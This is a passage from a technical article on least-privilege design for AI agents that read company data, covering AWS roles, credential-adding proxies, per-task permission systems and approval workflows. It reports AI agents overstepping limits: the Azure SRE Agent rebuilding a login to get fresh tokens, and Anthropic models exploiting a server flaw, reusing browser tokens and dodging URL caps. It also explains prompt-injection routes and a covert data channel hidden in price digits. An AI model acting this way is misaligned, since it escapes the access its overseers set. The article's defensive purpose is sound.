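The function still takes two parameters, a folder and a month, and works for the sales report. But a caller who enters `payroll` as the folder gets the salaries if the function's role can read that folder. Since nothing checks the month either, a caller can reach any CSV file the role can read by splitting the file's name between the two parameters. This gives the agent almost the same read access as the function's role, without any change to a permissions policy. AWS had a similar problem with its Python kit, where a package name that looked like harmless text could change a command.

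Limiting the function's role to `sales-input/` would contain this mistake, so a broker still needs a narrow role. It wouldn't protect the customer names inside the sales files, because the general version returns whole rows. A function that accepts a database query as text has the same weakness, because the caller can ask for anything the function can read. Kenney and colleagues list what a broker should check outside the model: the destination, request type, path, input format, customer and the user's rights.

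Brokers can also run on a company's own servers. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs each tool server in a separate container beside the agent. The platform normally gives a service's key only to the tool server that needs it, so the program that runs the model doesn't have it. The paper reports no attack tests, and a model that follows a hidden instruction could still call any tool the server offers.

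A broker can still work for large jobs, since the function can process the data where it is stored. In October 2026 AWS let agents start workflows in Step Functions, its service for running jobs in a fixed sequence. The agent decides when to start a workflow and what input to pass, and the workflow determines the steps. The Gateway can also return a task number immediately so that the agent can collect the result later.

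### A proxy that adds the credential

A coding agent may need a live service such as GitHub, but putting a key in its sandbox can go wrong even without an attacker. In an early test, the Azure SRE Agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens on its disk.

A credential-adding proxy keeps the key outside, as OpenAI's shell tool does:

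1. The code sends a normal request, with a placeholder where the key would go or with no key.
2. The request goes through the proxy, which checks the destination against its rules.
3. The proxy adds the real key and forwards the request.
4. The code receives the answer.

Several companies now sell proxies that add keys to an agent's requests, and NVIDIA recommends that companies inject secrets without exposing them to the agent. In Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), the developer writes a few lines of code for each site, and the proxy runs them on every request to that site. With Infisical (2026), the developer supplies a pattern that matches the site's address and specifies where the key goes in the request. Khan (2026) ran a coding agent for five minutes in a sandbox from Docker. The agent called Anthropic's API dozens of times, but a search of its environment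 variables found no key.

A proxy can hide a key from hostile code and still let that code misuse it. If the proxy's only rule is to add the key to requests for github.com, the code can do everything the key allows on GitHub for as long as the session runs. Microsoft therefore gives the tool in the sandbox a handle that works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A handle for saving a change to one repository doesn't work for another.

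Microsoft's documentation for the same agent describes a weaker design, in which a separate service gives a short-lived token to the tool's own process. The documentation says this makes credential theft "structurally impossible", which seems too strong because hostile code running beside that process might be able to copy the token. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the product.

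Even the narrow handles leave some problems:

- **Secrets can arrive as data.** Microsoft's agent came across a password in a customer's code, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model sees them.
- **An approved action can be wrong.** The agent was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines. When a logging service failed after the third, it relied on its memory of an earlier case and shut the machine down anyway.
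- **There may be another way around the control.** Microsoft recently found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through a different one.

For S3, the proxy has to do more than add a key, because AWS expects a signature calculated from each request. It could apply a rule like this:

```text
Method      GET
Host        agent-files.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com
Path        /sales-input/north/2026-11.csv
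Action      sign with the storage role and forward
Otherwise   refuse
```

The proxy gives the code about the same access as a presigned URL, but hostile code has no link to pass on. However, the company has to run the proxy and keep its rules up to date. The proxy must also read encrypted requests, so the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate. According to AWS, AgentCore's Code Interpreter has accepted companies' own certificates since March 2026, so a company could probably run such a proxy in its VPC.

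### A test of one credential vault

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested a proxy of this kind, the company's own Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. The vault stores a connector for each outside service, with the service's address and key. Code in the sandbox sees only the connector's identifier, and the vault adds the key to requests for that address.

The researchers ran two experiments, one with a GitHub connector and the other with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance.

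| What they tried from inside the sandbox | Result |
|---|---|
| Searched 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations for credentials | Found none |
| Inspected their own request to GitHub before it left | It contained no key |
| Sent the request to GitHub | GitHub accepted it |
| Sent requests to three sites that repeat back what they receive | No key came back |
| Called OpenAI's API, which neither connector covered | OpenAI refused the request for lack of a key |
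| Contacted the AWS and Google metadata services | No answer within six seconds |

All 16 probes, covering seven types of control, met their expected security outcome, but one of the two connectors didn't work. FRED requires its key in the web address, but the connector sent it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. The researchers scored working connections separately from security, which is why this failure isn't counted among the 16. No key leaked, but a company with dozens of connectors could expect some to fail this way.

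The researchers tested whether the code could find the key or send it to the wrong place, but not whether hostile code could misuse a service it was allowed to call. They estimated that the vault lowered this risk, for a connector with too many permissions, only from 20 to 15 out of 25. They also didn't test whether the key could leak when an approved site redirects a request to another address.

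Sixteen probes run by the product's developers in their own account show that the basic mechanism can work, but they are weak evidence that the product is secure. The paper describes the study as a functional check and calls for independent testing.

### Mounted file systems

AI agents tend to look for files on the local disk, but companies keep much of their data in S3. AWS's own engineers had this problem with Kiro and Claude Code, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Downloading the files helped only until the agent condensed a long conversation and lost track of its session.

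The file systems that a company can attach to AgentCore Runtime avoid this problem. AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime* describes one of them, S3 Files, which presents a bucket as a folder. Code can open files of up to 48 TiB, search folders and process thousands of small files without needing a link or download for each one. This suits unplanned analysis better than the other arrangements do.

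Mounting a file system doesn't remove the credentials, though, because the agent's role needs permission to mount it and hostile code on the machine can use that role. AWS's release notes up to November 2026 mention mounts for Runtime and Harness but not for Code Interpreter, so using a mount means running generated code on the agent's own machine.

A company that accepts this can make the folder read-only by leaving out the write permission, and can limit the mount to one part of the file system. The agent must also run in a VPC. When several sessions write to the same folder, AWS recommends using file locks or giving each session its own file names, so that one session doesn't overwrite another's work.

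### Fixed functions or open-ended analysis?

Sonrai argues for gateway functions on the grounds that agents often use AWS resources in a "repeatable or predictable pattern". The monthly sales report fits this pattern well. Once a developer has written `monthly_sales`, the model only has to pick a region and a month, and the company might not need generated code at all. It would then lose little by adopting Sonrai's suggested ban on creating code interpreters.

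The recommendation works less well when the manager asks why northern sales fell in November. The model might compare discounts, look at individual customers, then check whether one large order had slipped into December. Nobody can write a function for each of these steps in advance, and totals by product wouldn't answer the question. AWS sells Code Interpreter for this kind of work, where an agent solves a problem in several steps and revises its code as it goes.

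But an unplanned calculation can sometimes use data that a developer selected in advance. The developer could write a function that returns one region's rows for one month, with customers' names replaced by numbers. The agent program would put those rows in a sandbox without a role, where the model could run any Python on them. To get December's rows, the agent would call the function again. Sonrai's ban wouldn't prevent this, because AWS's ready-made interpreter would still be available.

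This combination probably covers most questions about the sales figures. It fails when the answer is somewhere the developer didn't expect, such as in the records of a delayed delivery. An agent with access to the whole bucket might find those records by itself, but this one has to tell the manager it can't see them, and a developer then has to decide whether to add a function.

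## How small can a role be before the agent stops being useful?

A developer who limits an agent to selected data has to guess what its user will ask. If the guess is too narrow, the agent can't answer, as with the delayed delivery, but if it is too wide, a hidden instruction can direct the agent to the payroll files.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the same problem with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user logs in with an older type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (code project) the user can open. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token with read access to only that repository would be enough, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may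 involve a different repository.

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* reports that companies typically give agents a broad role, with a fixed set of credentials for every tool they might ever need. People and ordinary programs also tend to have more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Some of the other 99% may matter in an emergency, but most of it probably doesn't.

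### Trimming a role from its logs

IAM Access Analyzer can propose a narrower policy for a role based on the requests logged during a trial run. AWS recommends adding a permissions boundary and reviewing the role again every quarter to remove permissions the agent no longer needs.

The developer has to use judgement to correct each proposal. Suppose the trial covers October and November, and the log shows that the code opened `sales-input/north/2026-10.csv` and `sales-input/north/2026-11.csv`. A policy that allows only those files fails in December, because the new file has a different name. The developer has to decide whether the job needs the northern folder or all four regions, which can't be determined from the log.

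A trial can miss yearly jobs, and a developer doing a quarterly review in summer can remove a permission that the agent will need again in January. The developer can avoid this by keeping a list of yearly jobs and checking it before removing a permission.

Logs are also less reliable for generated code than for an ordinary program. Given the same request, the model may list the folder one month and open the file by name the next, so the log mixes what the job requires with what the model happened to try.

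AWS's default logs leave out most of what the developer needs. According to BeyondTrust, AWS records calls to a code interpreter only if the customer turns on an extra logging category called data events. Reads and writes of individual S3 objects belong to the same category, so the default logs wouldn't show that the code had opened a file.

Even with data events on, the log records who called the interpreter, when and from which address, but not what the code did. AWS automatically logs the shell commands that people submit to a hosted agent, but for a code interpreter the developer has to set up log delivery, which then records both the submitted code and its output. If the code prints customers' names, they end up in this log, so the log needs the same protection as the spreadsheets.

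AWS also warns against widening a role after every access error without checking whether the request was legitimate. This matters more for agents than for ordinary software because a hidden instruction can make an agent's code request a payroll file. The log then shows the same "access denied" entry as it would for a legitimate request that the policy failed to cover. A developer who widens the role to clear the error gives the attacker access to the file.

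### Fitting permissions to each task

Several research groups want software to work out a new set of permissions for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) places a checker between an agent and its tools. A language model writes the rules, and a separate program compares each new set with the previous one. A set that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but somebody has to approve one that adds any.

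In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice requests. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs three more tools to do this, and adding them requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Forwarding it would require adding permission to send email, which the approver can refuse even if the instruction misleads the model that writes the rules.

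Shi and colleagues tested this on two collections of simulated tasks and attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results come from a setting that automatically approved every addition, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, careful human review cut the attack success rate to zero, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

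The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model that falls for many injections. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Better models therefore leave fewer attacks for the rules to stop, although Progent still stopped about nine in ten of those that got past Claude Sonnet 4.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates an agent's permissions instead of asking a model for them. Services such as Gmail group their operations into bundles called scopes, and a user who connects an app grants it one or more of these. MiniScope lists the operations in the agent's plan and solves an optimisation problem to find the least powerful set of scopes that covers them all. It then asks the user to allow those scopes once or always, and blocks any call outside them.

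MiniScope calculates scopes quickly. For requests that involved several applications, it took 5.23 seconds, compared with 4.91 for an ordinary agent and 20.5 when GPT-5 chose the scopes. Models also often chose badly. The best commercial models of the time found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which leading models left out permissions that a job needed and also granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Telling a model to be stricter or more generous can't correct both mistakes.

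Zhu and colleagues also checked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six with more access than their advertised functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail, when 32 would have covered its read-only functions. The companies may have changed these connectors since December 2025.

More precise permissions interrupt users more often. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Somebody who makes 20 requests a day would get about 4 to 12 prompts.

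There can also be more than one smallest role. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is the only one. A sales agent might be able to answer a question from either the customer database or the invoice folder. Neither source contains the other, so somebody has to decide which is less sensitive.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a third approach, elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, within limits set by its owner, from a program that issues credentials. The loans expire and draw on a budget that refills over time. The agent sees the price before it chooses. Ignoring a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is:

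```text
price = total weight of borrowed permissions × 1 / (1 − p)

weights:  read 1, write 3, administer 9
p:        the share of a forbidden combination the session already has
```

The main combination the issuer forbids is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 when one of these is present and 3 when two are. The issuer always refuses to add the third.

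Suppose an agent has read public comments, which count as untrusted input, and now has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository gives the agent a way to send data out, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, or 14 with the surcharge. An agent that reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for six more, at the rate of 14, uses 93 units. An agent that borrows both for 20 minutes at the start, at the rate of 12, uses 240.

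This is only a proposal. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate it, and they say nobody knows whether agents will respond to the prices. They cite a discouraging test with 544 scenarios, in which six of eleven agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. The fixed prohibition looks more valuable than the prices, because it works whatever the agent does. In their simulated attack, the hijacked agent borrowed read access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out, but the issuer still refused to let it publish anything.

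*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such systems by wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. The evidence for the three is uneven:

| System | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | About the same as without it | 39.9% down to 1.0%; 70.3% down to 3.9% | Approval for 6% of rule changes |
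| MiniScope | Not among its tests | Not among its tests | 1–6% more time; prompts on 18–60% of requests |
| Elastic least privilege | Untested | One illustrative simulation | Unmeasured |

### Why rules on tool calls don't fit code

Progent and MiniScope share the weakness that rules on tool calls have with a code interpreter. Two calls show the difference:

```text
read_file   path = "sales-input/north/2026-11.csv"
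run_code    code = "import pandas as pd ..."
```

A rule can check the path given to a file tool, but a shell command can contain a whole program. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) works with Pi, an open-source coding agent with this split. Pi's tools for reading, writing and editing each take a file path, while its shell tool takes a free-form command. Blocking the shell tool would stop the agent from running the code it has written.

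When a user runs Progent as a separate proxy, it also can't check functions built into the agent. A developer can close that gap by building Progent into the agent.

*Authority Is Not a String* sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text or tool output, so instructions hidden there can't influence the ceiling. A company can do something similar for a code interpreter by having the agent program work out which files the job needs from the manager's request, then write a session policy for those files before the model sees the spreadsheet.

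A role limited to the files known to be needed at the start blocks access to any others the agent later finds it needs. If a note in November's spreadsheet refers to a separate file of returned goods, the code can't open that file. The agent has to request access, and an outsider may have written the note that prompted the request.

### Leaks that break no rule

Suppose the same agent also prepares the monthly price list for the company's public website. Its role needs these two statements:

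```json
[
  {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
   "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::agent-files/sales-input/*"},
  {"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:PutObject",
   "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::public-site/prices/*"}
]
```

Each statement is narrow, and a reviewer would probably approve both. But a hidden instruction can make the code copy customers' names and discounts into the price list, where anyone can read them. The role allows the read and the write, and the VPC endpoint's policy does too because both buckets belong to the company.

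The danger comes from holding private data, untrusted input and an outside channel together, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Reviewing permissions one at a time can't reveal this combination. Revoking the read permission halfway through a session doesn't help either, because the data is already in the sandbox, so Parkinson and colleagues count every permission a session has held, including expired ones.

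Splitting the job can break up the combination:

| Step | Can read | Can write | Runs generated code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse | Private sales files | A draft folder | Yes |
| Check | The draft folder | An approved folder | No, a fixed program |
| Publish | The approved folder | The public bucket | No, a fixed program |

Hostile code in the analysis step can now reach the customers' names but not the website. The check matters as much as the split because, as Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, when one agent can write where another can read, their permissions combine. Without the check, the analysis step could write the names into the draft and the publishing step would put them online. Parkinson and colleagues make the related point that starting a new session achieves nothing if it reads the same private data again.

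The checking program should therefore accept very little, such as a known product code and a price on each line. Hostile code could still leak a small amount of data through the prices. If the list has 200 products and the code can choose the two digits after each decimal point, each price can carry one of 100 values. The code could then send about 166 bytes a month, enough for several customers' names. Comparing each price with the company's own records would prevent this, but then the company would hardly need an agent to write the list.

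*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) applies the same idea to tools. The agent plans all its steps before it reads any outside data, and each step gets only the tool it needs. An agent that must add up costs and email the total can't send email while it is calculating. Text in a file can't add a step to the plan, but it can still end up in the email. In the paper's example, an attacker who controls a company report can get hostile text into a summary that the agent sends to the chief executive.

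Some work can't be split this way. Moving private code into a public repository, for example, requires the very access that the split prevents. For such jobs, Parkinson and colleagues suggest having the owner approve each exception, or having a trusted program clean the material before another session publishes it.

### What agents do when a request fails

A tighter role produces more refusals, so it matters how agents respond to them. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported cases in which its models had worked around obstacles on real websites, during tests and internal use. It called most of this persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's analysis tool, it found a flaw in the server and used it to finish the calculation. Mythos 5 reached public data that normally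 costs money by using access tokens that the websites gave to visitors' browsers.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes Anthropic as saying the cases had "minimal real-world impact". As far as Anthropic knew, none involved customer data. They still matter for permissions, because the models usually had an ordinary task and no attacker was steering them.

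Such behaviour seems to be rare in daily use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, while trying to complete users' tasks, sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks inside the company, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. If another company's agents behaved similarly and produced a million responses a month, it could still see up to 100 such cases.

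ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing training exercises that rewarded models for getting around restrictions, but that the company says training alone may not be enough. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that even if a model refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. A prompt instruction such as "read only the northern region's files" can guide the model, but only a check outside the model can enforce it.

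Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such check. A separate classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. ANI reports that Anthropic's tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web actions stopped all the cases from October when the company reran them. That is weak evidence that the tools would stop new tricks, because Anthropic already knew about these cases.

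A limit outside the model can also fail if it restricts the wrong thing. Anthropic had capped the length of the web addresses that some of its fetching tools accept, partly to prevent attacks, but several models got around the cap with free link-shortening services. A list of approved sites would have been harder to get around.

Rewording a request doesn't get an agent past S3's permission check, which depends on the identity, the operation and the object. After a refusal, the agent can succeed only with other credentials or by another route. Before tightening a role, a developer should remove any other keys from the sandbox and make sure that the agent's own role can't open the same files.

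Clearer refusals may also help. S3's "access denied" error doesn't explain what to do next, whereas Progent returns an explanation so that the agent can carry on with the rest of its task. The agent program could send the model a message that the file is outside this task's permissions, that the model should not look for another way in, and that it can ask for access. If the refusals continue, the program can end the session. The message won't stop hostile code, but it gives an agent that is only trying to finish the report a better option than a workaround.

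### Who grants an exception

A developer can handle an agent's unexpected needs by approving access in advance, granting it temporarily under fixed rules, or asking a person each time.

| Method | Delay | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | None | Blocks work nobody foresaw; leaves unused access in place |
| Temporary access under fixed rules | Probably seconds | Grants a request that a hidden instruction caused, if it fits the rules |
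| Approval by a person | Until somebody answers | Approves harmful requests out of habit; refuses unfamiliar but legitimate ones |

For temporary access, AWS suggests a small program that grants permissions for one operation and withdraws them afterwards. In the sales example, the agent would request the northern delivery records from this program, which would check the request against a list and issue credentials limited to that folder. The storage role behind those credentials has to cover everything on the list, so only this program should be able to take it on. Since AWS sessions last at least 15 minutes, the access can outlast a short job.

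The program can't determine whether the manager's question or a hidden instruction caused the request, so its list should contain only data that would be safe for this session to read. Delivery records are a reasonable choice if the sandbox can't send them out, but a poor one if the same session will publish something.

Human approval adds judgement, but people tire of prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't measure how many bad ones got through, but somebody who approves nearly everything is probably not reading closely. Progent's result suggests that if a program handles the changes that only narrow access, a person sees 6 changes in 100 and can give each one more attention.

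The approver also needs a trustworthy description. Parkinson and colleagues advise building it from facts the issuing program holds, because a hidden instruction could shape the agent's own explanation. A request from the sales agent might look like this:

```text
Task        Why did northern sales fall in November?
Holds now   read sales-input/north/
Asks for    read deliveries/north/ for 15 minutes
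Has read    a spreadsheet uploaded by a customer
Can send    nothing outside the sandbox
```

If the last line named a public bucket, the manager would have a good reason to refuse, whatever the agent said it needed the records for.

When the manager is at the keyboard, answering a prompt takes a few seconds, but if the monthly report runs at three in the morning, nobody will answer until the office opens. For the overnight job, it makes more sense to approve the known files in advance, let every other request fail, and have the agent list in the report the data it couldn't open.
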